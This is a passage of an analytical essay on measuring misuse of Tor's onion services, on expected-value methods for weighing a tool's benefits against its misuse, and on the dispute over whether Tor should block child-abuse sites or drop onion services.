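The charity's counts for shorter periods in 2024 vary widely. It identified 5,240 abuse-hosting services between 10 and 17 March, and 20,918 between 3 and 10 April. The number of services quadrupled in less than a month, but the number of images and videos rose by only 9%, from 424,949 to 464,263, as one would expect if many of the extra addresses led to the same collections. The size of the reported increase therefore depends on whether one counts services or files.

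Tampere University's *Tor network research raised an early alarm* (2025) describes a European project that detected 50,000 onion addresses distributing abuse material in 2025, more than the Canadian charity had found since 2017. The Canadian total covers only services that hosted the files themselves, so the difference doesn't show that the problem suddenly grew.

### Searches

Searches are better evidence of what people want than sites are. Nurmi and colleagues analysed 110 million search sessions on Ahmia, a search engine for onion sites, and found that 11.1% explicitly sought child abuse material, while 32.5% contained some sexual phrase. Tampere University later summarised the result as 11% of search queries "on Tor", but the study covered one search engine and counted sessions, which can contain several queries.

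Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) report a newer, higher figure in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*. Of almost 20 million Ahmia searches over 140 days in 2025, more than 3 million, or over 15%, contained a banned term. Ahmia's list of 1,281 banned terms includes broad sexual words because its operators associate such searches with attempts to find abuse material. The new percentage counts searches instead of sessions and uses broader criteria, so the rise from 11.1% to over 15% is not evidence that demand grew.

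Searches for abuse material on Ahmia fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while its total number of searches doubled. Ó Ciardha and colleagues credit Ahmia's decision to block these searches and show links to help instead. Some people probably stopped looking, but others may have switched to other search engines, since 21 of the 26 most-used Tor search engines that Nurmi and colleagues tested returned abuse sites. People who already know where to go don't need a search engine, which *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots* suggests is why few searchers in its experiment showed interest in drug sites.

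### Files, accounts and victims

None of the percentages measures how many people, most of them children, are harmed in these cases. The closest substitute is the number of files. Since 2017 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection has identified about 2.85 million abuse images and videos on onion services, and another 29.9 million confirmed or suspected ones that were hosted on the ordinary web but made accessible through onion services. A study that looked only at what onion sites host would therefore miss most of the material that people find through them.

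The number of files is a poor measure of the number of victims. One child may appear in thousands of images, and copying an image adds to the harm without adding another victim. Barker and colleagues cite research in which survivors describe feeling victimised again each time somebody views the material. The number of views would be a better measure of this harm, but often only the company storing the files knows it. Barker and colleagues also cite a study of one Tor-based abuse forum in which 94% of members, or 90,934 accounts, had tried to download material through a link.

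Police seizures have produced larger numbers. In April 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, announced it had seized a streaming platform that, according to Tampere University, had 72,000 abuse videos and 1.8 million accounts. One person may open several accounts, and accounts accumulate over the years, so the account total isn't comparable with the number of daily Tor users. It is still strong evidence that the requests Owen and Savage saw were not mainly from police scanners.

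None of these studies counted the victims of fraud, threats or ransomware sent through Tor to the ordinary internet. Collecting more data is risky, because a record of who connected and when could help someone identify the users Tor is supposed to protect.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what somebody is trying to decide.

| Question | What to count | Closest figure for Tor |
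|---|---|---|
| What share of users do harm? | Users | About 6.7% connected to onion services on an average country-day in 2019, some of them for harmless reasons |
| Which onion sites do people look up most? | Requests | Over 80% of classified requests went to abuse sites in 2014 |
| How much of the network's capacity do onion services use? | Traffic | 1.5% in 2014 and 3.4% in 2015, for all onion services |
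| How much abuse material is on offer? | Sites without their copies, and files | About a fifth of onion sites; 2.85 million files found since 2017 |
| How many people could a warning message reach? | Searches | Over 3 million in 140 days on Ahmia |
| How many people get hurt? | Victims | None |

Percentages are a poor guide to the amount of harm, because they also depend on how many harmless users there are. Mathewson wanted onion services to become useful to ordinary people, for things like personal blogs or private messages. Suppose 100 people on a network of 10,000 are distributing abuse material, and 90,000 newspaper readers then join. The share of users who do harm falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the 100 people are still distributing the same material. A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard is reducing harm therefore needs counts of offenders, views or victims as well as percentages.

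## Weighing the benefits of a tool against its misuse

A developer deciding whether to publish a tool has to compare the good it would do with the harm, because a tool that helps fraudsters may help many more people do useful work. The comparison should count only the good and harm that wouldn't happen without the tool. If a fraudster would have committed the same fraud with another program, keeping this one private would not have prevented it.

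### Thomas Douglas's expected-value procedure

In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas starts from a standard way of comparing gambles, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. A coin toss that pays $10 for heads and costs $5 for tails has an expected value of $2.50, so it is worth taking.

His main example is a team deciding whether to find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The knowledge has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. There are four possible futures, because the vaccine and the attack could each happen or not.

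| Future | Probability | Lives saved, minus lives lost | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 47.5% | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 2.5% | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Both | 2.5% | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | −2,500 |

On average, the project would lead to 2,500 more deaths than dropping it would, so the team should drop it. This conclusion depends heavily on the 5% chance of an attack. At 2%, the project would save 500 lives on average, and hardly anyone could tell a 2% chance from a 5% one.

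For real decisions, Douglas proposes five steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each option. There are usually more than two options, since a team can also publish part of its work or restrict who receives it.
2. Combine the outcomes into possible futures, as in the table.
3. Estimate the value and probability of each future.
4. Calculate the expected value of each option.
5. Choose the option with the highest.

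The flu example assumes that nobody else would make the discovery. Usually somebody else might, so a team that goes ahead is "replacing one gamble with another". If there were an 80% chance that another team would publish the same result at the same time, the first team's decision would matter only in the other 20% of cases. Going ahead would then lose 500 lives on average instead of 2,500, so it would still be a mistake.

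### A formula for general-purpose software

A popular program is almost certain to do some good and some harm, so its developer can work with numbers of people instead of the probability of a single event:

net effect = U × b × (1 − s) − M × h × (1 − t)

U is the number of legitimate users and M the number of misusers. Each legitimate user gains a yearly benefit b, and each misuser does yearly harm h. A share s of legitimate users and a share t of misusers have an equally good substitute. Multiplying the benefit by (1 − s) and the harm by (1 − t) leaves the marginal effect, which is the good or harm that would not have occurred without the tool.

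Suppose Tabhand, the hypothetical browser-automation library, has 200,000 legitimate users who each save time worth $50 a year, and 30% of them could do as well with another library. The marginal benefit is 200,000 × $50 × 0.7, or $7.0 million a year. Suppose also that 1,000 misusers each do $20,000 of harm, or $20 million in total. If 90% of them have an equally good substitute, only $2.0 million of that harm is due to Tabhand, leaving a net benefit of $5.0 million. If only 50% do, Tabhand is responsible for $10 million of harm, and the result is a net harm of $3.0 million. The library breaks even when 65% of misusers have an equally good substitute.

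Misusers are 0.5% of all users in each of these cases, so the share of misusers can't tell the developer whether to publish.

Without accounting for substitutes, Tabhand does $10 million of good and $20 million of harm. If the same share of legitimate users and misusers had a substitute, both totals would shrink by that share and the result would still be a loss, for example $7.0 million at 30%. Tabhand comes out ahead only if misusers are much more likely than legitimate users to have an alternative. Anyone who defends a tool like this by saying that criminals could use something else must therefore also show that far fewer honest users could.

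A safeguard can change the result. Suppose a speed limit cuts misuse by 40% and the benefit by 5%.

| Option | Net effect if t = 0.9 | Net effect if t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Tabhand private | $0 | $0 |
| Publish it without a speed limit | +$5.0 million | −$3.0 million |
| Publish it with a speed limit | +$5.45 million | +$0.65 million |

The speed limit gives the best result in both columns, so the developer can choose it without knowing which value of t is right.

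This assumes that the limit stops people with and without substitutes at the same rate. At t = 0.5, there are 500 misusers in each group. If the 400 people it stops all have substitutes, they do the same harm with other tools, and the net effect is −$3.35 million. If none of them have substitutes, it is +$4.65 million. The actual result is probably better than the table shows, because misusers who lack the skill to remove the limit often can't find other tools either.

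The formula simplifies in other ways:

- It treats a substitute as either equally good or useless. A spammer whose next-best program is half as fast would still do a lot of harm without Tabhand. A more careful developer would set h to the difference between the harm done with Tabhand and the harm done without it.
- It uses one average for all misuse. Ticket resellers have plenty of other programs, while an abusive former partner who can't program may have none. It is better to calculate the harm for each entry on the library's misuse list and add up the results.
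- It separates users from misusers, although honest users can do harm too, as the people who swamped cURL with reports did. Their harm belongs in the calculation as well.

#### Finding the numbers

Researchers use the same logic to assess AI models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the harm from attacks in which criminals make no significant use of AI, such as ransomware against a small company, and then how much harm full use of AI would add. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends basing such estimates on past frequencies, case studies and expert review. It also describes a useful way to test whether reviewers simply accept the numbers they receive. Researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert.

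*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies the idea of marginal risk to AI models that anyone can download. Its framework also covers existing defences, which matter because a bank that already blocks most fraudulent sign-ups will lose less to a new sign-up tool. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, so the marginal risk of most software is a guess.

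### Do criminals have better options than Tor?

In February 2005 Aaron Cannon, who was thinking of donating bandwidth to Tor, asked on its mailing list whether the good uses outweighed the bad ones. The reply, in *questions of morality* (2005), quoted the project's FAQ. An older version of the Tor Project's *Abuse FAQ* gives the full argument: criminals "already have better options", such as stolen phones and hijacked computers, so taking Tor away is unlikely to stop them, while ordinary people don't have the time or money to work out how to get privacy. The FAQ therefore rejects the view that Tor is simply a trade-off between good and bad uses.

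In terms of the formula, the Tor Project claims that t is close to 1 and s is close to 0. This is the right kind of argument, since it makes different claims about the two groups. If both claims were true, Tor would be worth having even if criminals did more harm with it than everybody else gained from it.

The Tor Project's current answer, *Doesn't Tor enable criminals to do bad things?*, makes the more cautious claim that criminals have "other options". If those options are slower, more expensive or riskier, some crimes would not happen without Tor. It also says that removing Tor is unlikely to stop criminals, but a developer needs to know how much crime that would prevent, and even a partial reduction could be large.

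There is some evidence that people who can no longer misuse one tool switch to another. A coordinated group was using Tor to disrupt conversations on Freenode, a chat network. When Freenode labelled everyone arriving through Tor as an anonymous user, the group could no longer blend in and went back to its other ways of hiding. But according to the FAQ, repeatedly banning a single troublemaker often works, because the person gets bored and leaves. If a little inconvenience stops some people, losing Tor would probably stop some too.

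The value of t also depends on the crime. There are many ways to hide where a threat came from, but far fewer ways to run an illegal website for years that thousands of strangers can find while the police can't find its server. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that onion services made about ten times as many abuse files accessible on the ordinary web as they hosted themselves. Offenders can evidently store files without Tor, but many use it to tell one another where the files are.

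The claim about ordinary people also needs qualifying. Someone who only wants to hide their browsing from their internet provider, a common reason for using Tor in the Tor Project's survey, might do nearly as well with a VPN, which sends traffic through a company's server. A dissident whose government could force that company to hand over its records has a stronger reason to use Tor. Such people may be a minority of users, but they gain the most, so s should be the share of the total benefit that people could get elsewhere, not the share of users with an alternative.

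The substitution argument is therefore strong for crimes that only require hiding the source of a message and weaker for hidden websites. The FAQ contains no estimate of t for either.

A newer version of the Tor Project's *Abuse FAQ* uses the same reasoning to argue against a backdoor, a built-in way to identify users. Criminals would move to other tools, and everyone who stayed would have weaker protection. The argument is stronger here because a backdoor is most likely to drive away misusers who can switch to other tools, as in the example where Tabhand's speed limit made things worse.

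### Would somebody else build it anyway?

Some developers argue that holding a tool back is pointless because somebody else will soon release one like it, but this is a prediction about other developers, since the substitute doesn't exist yet.

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. The project opposed non-consensual pornography, which made up 96% of online deepfakes in a 2019 study. Many participants thought that stopping work would only delay the technology. One leader said that the people behind a likely attempt to influence an election with the software would otherwise have used another app.

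This is plausible for people determined to influence an election, because finding another program takes much less work than making a convincing video. But another participant thought built-in restrictions would stop many of the people who make abusive pornography, because they want the result and have little interest in how the software works.

Even if a rival would release an equally good library in six months, keeping Tabhand private would avoid half a year's net loss, or $1.5 million at t = 0.5.

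The argument also applies to the benefits. If somebody else would have built the tool anyway, the developer deserves little credit for the good it does. A developer who says that clerks need Tabhand, and that spammers would soon have had an equally good tool without it, has to explain why that other tool would help only the spammers.

Publishing a tool does not necessarily replace one that someone else would have published. Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* makes this point about jobs. Some firms hire every qualified person they can find, so each person who joins makes the firm bigger. This weakens the argument, which people sometimes make, that working in a harmful industry is justified because someone else would take the job. Software can work the same way, since a second library may reach people who never found the first, and other developers can copy its code.

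A careful developer may hope to release a safer version of a tool before someone else releases a riskier one. This helps only if people who would misuse the tool stay with the safer version, and they have the most reason to switch. Leaders of the deepfake project worried that if they added restrictions, people would copy the code, remove the restrictions and gather in a community without the project's ethical rules.

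#### When every developer reasons the same way

Suppose there are five equally good libraries, and together they do the $10 million of good and $20 million of harm each year in the Tabhand example. If one disappeared, its users would move to the other four. Each developer can truthfully say that their own library makes no difference, but the five together do $10 million more harm than good. A speed limit on all five would cut the harm by $8 million and the benefit by $0.5 million, while a limit on only one would achieve almost nothing.

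According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model because it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies may behave recklessly partly because each expects its competitors to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how total risk can rise unnoticed if companies keep moving the baseline for measuring added risk. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the harm that existed just before it, total harm rises by 63%, although no single release looks serious.

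A developer can guard against this by doing the calculation twice, once for the tool alone and once for all similar tools together, measured from a fixed starting point. The first result helps the developer decide what to do alone, and the second shows whether developers should agree on common limits or whether a site that distributes their software should require them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

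The baseline can also change after release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging an AI model only by comparison with others that are available, and notes that a company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Suppose a developer publishes Tabhand because misusers can already use a similar online service, and that service then shuts down. If t falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a gain of $5.0 million a year becomes a loss of $3.0 million, and the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A free download should therefore have to pass the test at a lower value of t than an online service.

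### Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

In Rappert and Selgelid's volume, the psychologist Michael Smithson examines decisions in which people don't know how probable the outcomes are, or even what all the possible outcomes are.

People tend to underestimate whatever is missing from a list. In a classic study of why a car might not start, people judged specific causes more likely when the list named them than when it grouped them under "other". People also tend to start by dividing probability evenly, at about one-third each for three possibilities and one-seventh each for seven. A developer's estimate of the total risk of misuse therefore depends partly on how many possible misuses are listed.

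Smithson suggests asking one group of experts how likely it is that there will be any harmful consequences at all, and another how likely each item is on a long list that ends with "anything else". The second group's estimates should add up to more than the first group's, so the two results give a lower and an upper estimate. When experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, it typically does so less than half the time. They do better if somebody else chooses the range and asks them how likely it is to contain the right answer.

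#### Adding a middle option

Smithson also shows why choosing only between a ban and free publication can lead to contradictions. Suppose free publication scores 1 if no misuse follows and 0 if misuse does, while a ban prevents misuse but scores 0.7 because it also loses the benefits. Free publication is then the better choice if the chance of no misuse is above 70%.

Many people would want much stronger odds, say 10 to 1 against misuse, which is about a 91% chance that it won't happen. To be consistent, they would have to score the ban at 0.91, which means that losing the benefits hardly matters. At 100 to 1, they would have to score it at 0.99. People who demand near-certainty can't consistently believe that a ban would do serious damage.

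A third option, such as publication under supervision, resolves this. In one of Smithson's examples, supervised publication scores 0.99 without misuse and 0.1 with it, and a ban scores about 0.69. Free publication is then best if the odds against misuse are better than 10 to 1, supervision is best if they are between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1, and a ban is best if they are below 2 to 1. The speed limit is a similar third option for Tabhand.

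If experts put the odds somewhere between 5 to 1 and 50 to 1, the range includes the 10 to 1 threshold, so it doesn't settle the choice. Smithson leaves open whether to wait for more information, but recommends a sensitivity analysis, which means changing each number to see how much the result changes. For Tabhand without the speed limit, moving t from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the result by $8 million, while moving s from 0.2 to 0.4 changes it by $2 million. The developer should therefore focus research on t, for example by finding out what misusers did when a similar library disappeared.

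Smithson's scores work better for rare, severe misuse, such as an attack on a power grid, than for spam. Some misuse of a popular program is certain, so its developer should ask how likely the harm is to exceed some limit.

#### Bias, effort and worst cases

Estimates are also biased. Douglas notes that people exaggerate outcomes that affect themselves, which would lead a developer to overrate the value of their own program. Intuition would be biased too, but written numbers at least let others see the bias. The developer can ask someone with no stake in the release to estimate h and t.

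The full procedure would also take too long for many decisions. Douglas suggests simple rules for ordinary cases, such as going ahead unless there is a clear risk of misuse, and keeping the calculation for hard ones. An expert committee could do the calculation for everybody. Both approaches are compatible with the view that the best choice is the one with the highest expected value, because people may make better choices overall if they don't try to calculate each one.

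Expected value also ignores how widely the outcomes vary. Douglas describes a publication with a 50% chance of a good result worth 100 and an independent 50% chance of a bad one worth −100. Publishing and not publishing both have an expected value of zero, but only publishing could end in disaster. A developer who thinks it right to avoid such risks can give the worst outcomes extra weight. This would matter little for Tabhand's spam, which causes many small harms, but it could change the decision about releasing an agent that might shut down a hospital.

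### Harms without a price

The formula requires a dollar figure for each harm, but some harms don't have a sensible one. At $20,000 per misuser, a man who spends a year watching his former partner's online activity counts the same as 400 clerks each saving $50 worth of time. At $200,000, he counts the same as 4,000 clerks, so enough small savings can still offset the harm.

Douglas proposes calculating with the best available measure and treating the result as an imperfect guide. For medical research, the measure might be health-adjusted years of life, which would leave out lost privacy. The decision-maker then considers whether anything missing from the measure justifies choosing an option with a lower expected value. For Tabhand, the developer should express time and stolen money in dollars and list the number of surveillance victims separately. The record might read "+$5.0 million, and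 about 20 people under surveillance". This doesn't settle how to weigh the two parts, but it keeps a large dollar total from hiding the victims.

### Rights and convenience

Another objection is that some harms violate people's rights, and no amount of convenience for others can justify this. On this view, it would be wrong to weigh the clerks' savings against the harm of being watched, even if everyone agreed on how to measure that harm.

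Before calculating anything, the developer now checks whether the tool would give people the means to seriously violate somebody's rights. If it would, the developer counts only benefits of a similar kind in its favour. The result is close to Forge's test, which Tor passes more easily than a form-filling program does.

Like Forge's test, the check can't be absolute, because somebody can abuse almost any tool. The developer has to ask how many more people would suffer such violations because of the tool, which again requires an estimate of t. The check also doesn't settle disputes with rights on both sides, such as when Tor protects a journalist's sources but also hides people who share images of child abuse.

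### Who gains and who loses

The total can be positive even when some people benefit and others lose. At t = 0.9, the 140,000 legitimate users without a substitute gain $50 each from Tabhand. If each of the 100 misusers without a substitute defrauds 20 people, 2,000 people lose $1,000 each. The total is still +$5.0 million, but the people who lose money may never have heard of the library, and nobody asked them to accept the risk.

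The developer can calculate each group's gains and losses separately, then decide how much extra weight a victim's loss deserves. In this example, the total stays positive unless a dollar lost by a victim counts more than 3.5 times as much as a dollar gained by a user. Even if the total is positive, the developer has a reason to spend some of the gain on the people who lose, for example by giving site owners free tools to block abuse or paying someone to answer complaints.

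The people who benefit from Tor and the people harmed by its misuse may live in different countries. Some of the largest benefits go to people in repressive states who risk prison for what they read or write. Many of the harms probably occur elsewhere. The share of Tor users who connect to onion services is higher in free countries, but this is weak evidence about where the harm falls, because the users' victims may live in other countries.

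The calculation for Tor has to cover people in every country the network affects, with separate totals to show who bears the harm. A government in a free country that considered only its own citizens would count much of the harm but miss some of the largest benefits, such as the protection of dissidents in other countries. It might then block Tor at home and leave it available abroad. The block would also reduce the dissidents' protection, because users in free countries are part of the crowd that hides them.

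## Changing the design: the dispute over Tor's onion services

In the Tabhand example, a speed limit turned a library that did more harm than good into one worth publishing. Tor's developers can make few changes of this kind because they deliberately built a network that nobody, including them, can police. The main dispute about that choice concerns onion services, the part of Tor that hides a website's location. Child protection groups want the Tor Project to block the onion services that share abuse material, or to stop supporting onion services altogether, but the Tor Project refuses to do either.

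### How Tor gives up the usual controls

The criminologist Ben Collier writes in *Infrastructural power* that internet services usually limit crime and abuse by designing the service to make abuse harder, moderating what users do, and cooperating with the police. Tor's developers gave up all three methods.

Design changes to curb abuse include scanning messages for known abuse images, collecting real names, and adjusting the interface to steer users away from abuse. Most of these measures work only if some part of the service can see what its users are doing, and Tor's developers prevented that by limiting what each relay can see.

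Tor has no accounts, so it cannot respond to complaints by banning people who break the rules, as a moderator would. The operator of an exit relay can refuse connections to a particular website, but users' software then picks a different exit, so the refusal has no effect on the network as a whole.

Tor collects no data that would be useful to the police, unlike services that cooperate by storing data about their users and handing it over on request. This is partly a matter of principle, but it also protects developers and relay operators, because there is little point in threatening them if they can't identify anyone.

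Tor does police the volunteers who run its relays. About ten trusted servers, called directory authorities, produce the list of relays that every user's software downloads. The Tor Project's *Directory authority expectations* asks their operators to exclude relays that are "a net harm to the network", such as those that spy on traffic. Only a small minority of the operators may work for the Tor Project, and no outsider should be able to dictate which relays they list. So Tor has a working system for removing relays that endanger users, but none for removing users or websites that endanger other people.

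### Three outlooks among Tor's people

To find out how the people behind Tor think about crime, Collier emailed 62 of them and interviewed 26, including nine developers, eight relay operators and three people who work on onion services. Collier also read more than sixteen years of mailing-list discussions and design documents. Collier identified three outlooks, though many interviewees combined more than one. The sample leans towards Europe and the United States, and it leaves out Tor's ordinary users.

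The engineers believe that privacy depends on how the internet is built. Internet providers can see who connects to what, which gives governments a convenient place to watch and censor, and Tor removes this point of control. The engineers see crime as a regrettable side effect of taking power away from the powerful, who also decide what counts as crime. Activism for gay rights, for example, is illegal in some countries. Many who hold this view support targeted police investigations but object to building social control into software, because they think it gives power to the state and to unelected developers.

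The engineers have responded to crime on Tor by trying to make Tor ordinary. One developer compared onion services to web encryption as it was around 2001, when people asked its users what they had to hide. Developers have since built Tor into the Brave browser, and news organisations use onion services to receive documents from whistleblowers. Ordinary uses like these might remove Tor's stigma, but they would not reduce the harm done by criminals who use it.

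Relay operators mostly see Tor as a neutral service, and several compared it to a knife. The neutral-tool argument has weaknesses, but the operators also have practical reasons to hold it. They receive the complaints and police visits, and European law gives some protection to companies that merely pass traffic along. One operator wanted to remove the botnets but doubted the law would allow it. Operators worry that if they start choosing what to carry, people will hold them responsible for whatever they let through.

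The activists' outlook became more prominent after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States in 2013. Activists see privacy as a political cause and want the Tor Project to say openly what Tor is for. They think its reputation as the "dark web" attracts criminals and puts off everybody else, so they promote Tor's use by journalists and human rights groups. They are also more willing to condemn harmful uses.

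Some people Collier places in this group doubt that onion services should exist. A core contributor told Collier, "I'm not really a fan of Onion Services myself", and complained that technical people tolerate what happens on them because the technology is so neat. Onion services might do great good in some possible world, they said, but maybe not in the present one. Elsewhere, Collier illustrates the engineers' outlook by quoting the same contributor's praise for technology that breaks up stale social structures. So even people who like disruption can have doubts about onion services, although we can't tell from a handful of interviews how common those doubts are.

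### The notices of 2024

When a child protection group finds abuse images on an ordinary website, it sends the hosting company a removal notice. An onion service hides its host, so the Canadian Centre for Child Protection argues that the Tor Project is the only organisation left to notify. In 2024 the charity sent the Tor Project several notices, some of them to its leaders. The notices contained counts of services hosting abuse images, and of files, for ten periods between March and September. The charity counted more than 30,000 services in the last period.

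In August 2025, the charity publicly called on Tor's administrators to block the sites, as Woolf (2025) reported for the Globe and Mail. Its strongest argument is that the Tor Project already steps in when the network itself is under threat, so it could also step in to protect children. The charity says the obstacle is "a question of values", not of technical feasibility.

The network's history supports the first part of this. In November 2021 Tor's staff announced the removal of a group of relays. They explained in the mailing-list thread *Recent rejection of relays* that they had no evidence these relays had attacked anybody, only that relays in that position could do so. Georg, who wrote the announcement, later clarified that a majority of the directory authorities had made the decision. But the removal protected Tor's users from Tor's own relays, whereas blocking a website would stop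 users from reaching something they want to see.

The Tor Project condemns the abuse but refuses to add "backdoors and censorship". It argues that weakening Tor would hurt the investigators who use it, as well as survivors, some of whom need privacy to seek support from one another. It repeats that criminals would have other options, and asks whether today's children will be grateful as adults if they can't speak safely.

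Elsewhere the Tor Project explains that it can't remove content from onion services because it doesn't host or control them and can't identify their owners. That is a good answer to a request to delete a file, but the charity wants Tor to stop helping people reach the sites, and a relay can refuse requests for a site without knowing where it is. The Tor Project is right that blocking would not be enough to stop abuse, but it could still be worth doing.

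### Could relays refuse to route to known abuse sites?

New visitors need an onion service's signed notice to connect to it, so Tor's directory relays could keep them from a known abuse site by refusing to store or hand out its notice. The relays can't read a site's address from its notice because the current protocol replaces the address with a scrambled label. But anyone who already knows the address can compute the label, according to a reply in *Are Onion Addresses Visible to Tor's Directory Services?*, a thread on Tor's forum. A relay with a list of abuse sites' addresses could therefore recognise their notices.

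Tor's developers considered a similar idea in August 2017. The Tor Project had just spoken out against racists, and an anonymous user asked it to back this up by having relays block a neo-Nazi site. In *Allow Tor relays to be configured to block selected hidden services*, Nick Mathewson, posting as nickm (2017), refused and gave six objections. One was that blocking would hardly work, because a site disappears only if every relay holding its notice refuses to serve it. He estimated that if 90% of operators blocked a site, it would still be reachable more than half the time.

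The arithmetic roughly supports him. Suppose that six relays hold each notice, as in 2014, that the network picks them at random every day, and that a visitor's software tries all six. If 90% of relays block the site, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so visitors could still reach it on 47% of days.

| Share of directory relays that block the site | Share of days on which visitors can still reach it |
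|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 95% | 26% |
| 99% | 6% |

Blocking a site works only if nearly all of about 4,800 directory relays take part. The forum reply says that removing a site would require the cooperation of most relay operators, but a bare majority would achieve almost nothing. Getting nearly all relays to take part would mean building blocking into the standard software and excluding relays that don't comply. The Tor Project can't do this alone, because the directory authorities decide which relays to exclude. The two could probably do it together, so the charity has a point about feasibility.

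#### Who would keep the list

The anonymous user suggested that relay operators could subscribe to a list of hate sites and decide for themselves whether to use it. alison (2017), a core contributor to Tor who shared the user's hatred of fascism, replied that fascists could then run as many relays as possible and block antifascist sites. According to the table, a hostile group with half of the directory relays could keep a site off the network on only about 2% of days, unless it could place its relays where that site's notices would go. mikeperry (2017), another Tor developer, noted that the newer protocol makes it harder to place relays this way.

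A compulsory list would be effective, and therefore much more dangerous. Mathewson's most important objection is that censorship is easier to compel once it is possible and routine. To make Tor block a dissident site today, a government would have to make developers write new software and persuade thousands of volunteers in many countries to run it. If a compulsory list existed, the government would only have to get one more entry added.

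The best reply is that child abuse images are an unusually narrow category. Countries disagree about what counts as hate speech or extremism, but nearly all outlaw these images, and child protection groups can check files against confirmed images. Mistakes would still happen. The phrase search that Nurmi and colleagues tested would wrongly flag about 14 of every 1,000 harmless sites, which is acceptable for a survey but too many for a blocklist. Matching known images should be more accurate, but it would miss new ones.

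The list would also have to be both secret and open to inspection. If the keeper published the addresses, the list would be a guide to abuse sites. The keeper could instead send relays only the scrambled labels, but then relay operators couldn't check whether someone had added a newspaper's site. Requiring several child protection groups in different countries to approve each entry would reduce this risk but not remove it, since governments could pressure those groups too.

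The directory authorities can already exclude relays, a power governments might like to use, and under Tor's rules they are supposed to resist outside interference. Defenders of a blocklist can argue that the authorities might also resist orders to block websites. But when the authorities exclude a relay, users' software chooses another, while a site blocked across the whole network can't be reached through Tor at all.

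#### Whether the sites would hide better

Mathewson also objected that a blocked site could change its address, so the list would need a growing, centralised system to keep up. But a popular site has to tell its visitors when it moves, so a search program that reads the same announcements could follow it. The charity's Project Arachnid already searches these forums. The site would also lose some visitors with each move.

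A commenter on Nick Mathewson's 2014 post about onion services raised a more serious problem with a blocklist. Police catch site operators through their mistakes, many of which they find by regularly scanning the sites. If sites that strangers can read soon get blocked, operators will stop letting strangers in, and neither the police nor the keeper of the list will be able to see the sites. The commenter concluded that anyone who supports a blocklist must want the operators to get away.

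That conclusion goes too far. The communities that Barker and colleagues studied include forums with hundreds of thousands of registered members, and a forum can't grow to that size without admitting strangers. Smaller, closed communities would be harder for the police to watch, but they would also reach fewer people. Blocking might both reduce the circulation of images and make it harder to find the children in them, but nobody has measured either effect.

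Search engines can reduce the circulation of abusive material without any change to Tor's relays. Ahmia's experience suggests that a search engine that blocks abusive searches can also direct people to sources of help. Juha Nurmi, who led the study of onion sites, told Tampere University that anonymity systems need technical reform and that their abusive users need public health programmes. Search engines can offer that help before the technical reform happens.

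#### What other users would lose

Most people use Tor to visit ordinary websites. A blocklist for onion services wouldn't affect their connections, which don't depend on the directory of onion services, but it could harm these users indirectly. Some volunteers would probably stop running relays for a network that censors, which would make it smaller and slower. Mathewson also feared that operators in some countries could become liable for whatever they chose not to block. Governments that had gotten onion sites blocked might next demand that exit relays block ordinary ones.

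Doing nothing also hurts Tor's honest users, because abuse on the network leads to calls to block Tor traffic. Barker and colleagues recommend that file-hosting services restrict uploads from anonymity networks, and they cite advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, that websites should consider blocking traffic from Tor. Such measures affect everyone who uses the Tor Browser, including people who have never visited an onion site.

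### Ending onion services

Some critics would abandon onion services and keep the browser. Barker and colleagues want the Tor Project to stop developing onion services or add safeguards against child abuse. Removing onion services entirely avoids the problem of who keeps the list, because nobody gets the power to choose which sites disappear.

The fullest case against onion services is *Tor Hidden Services Are a Failed Technology, Harming Children, Dissidents and Journalists* (2020), by Levine and Lynn, two computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They argue that onion services give dissidents a false sense of security, because a government with enough resources can find the server. The FBI took down Playpen, a child abuse site with more than 150,000 users, and by 2020 the operation had led to 898 arrests and the rescue of 296 children. A repressive state may likewise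 be able to find a dissident's site.

Levine and Lynn also argue that losing onion services would reduce privacy only slightly. Whistleblowers can reach a newspaper's ordinary website through the Tor Browser, and a dissident can use the browser to run a site on a server in a freer country. Most operators of legitimate onion services identify themselves, as the New York Times does, so they don't need to hide. Levine and Lynn are less careful about the harm, citing a finding that 83% of onion service traffic involves child abuse, which appears to repeat the confusion between requests and traffic.

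Playpen also weakens their case, because it shows that the police can act against large abuse sites without any change to Tor. The two points are compatible if finding a server is possible but takes a lot of resources. The police could then pursue the largest abuse sites but not the thousands of small ones, and a determined state could still find one particular dissident. Dissidents whom the state had not singled out would still get real protection.

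The alternatives they propose also have drawbacks. A company that rents out a server can close the account when a government complains, and a visitor who reaches an ordinary website through Tor depends on an exit relay that may be overloaded or hostile. The claim that legitimate services identify themselves holds for newspapers, but some messaging programs, such as Ricochet, use onion services to connect private individuals, who have no reason to announce themselves. The central question in the dispute is how many people depend on such uses, and neither side has published a good estimate.

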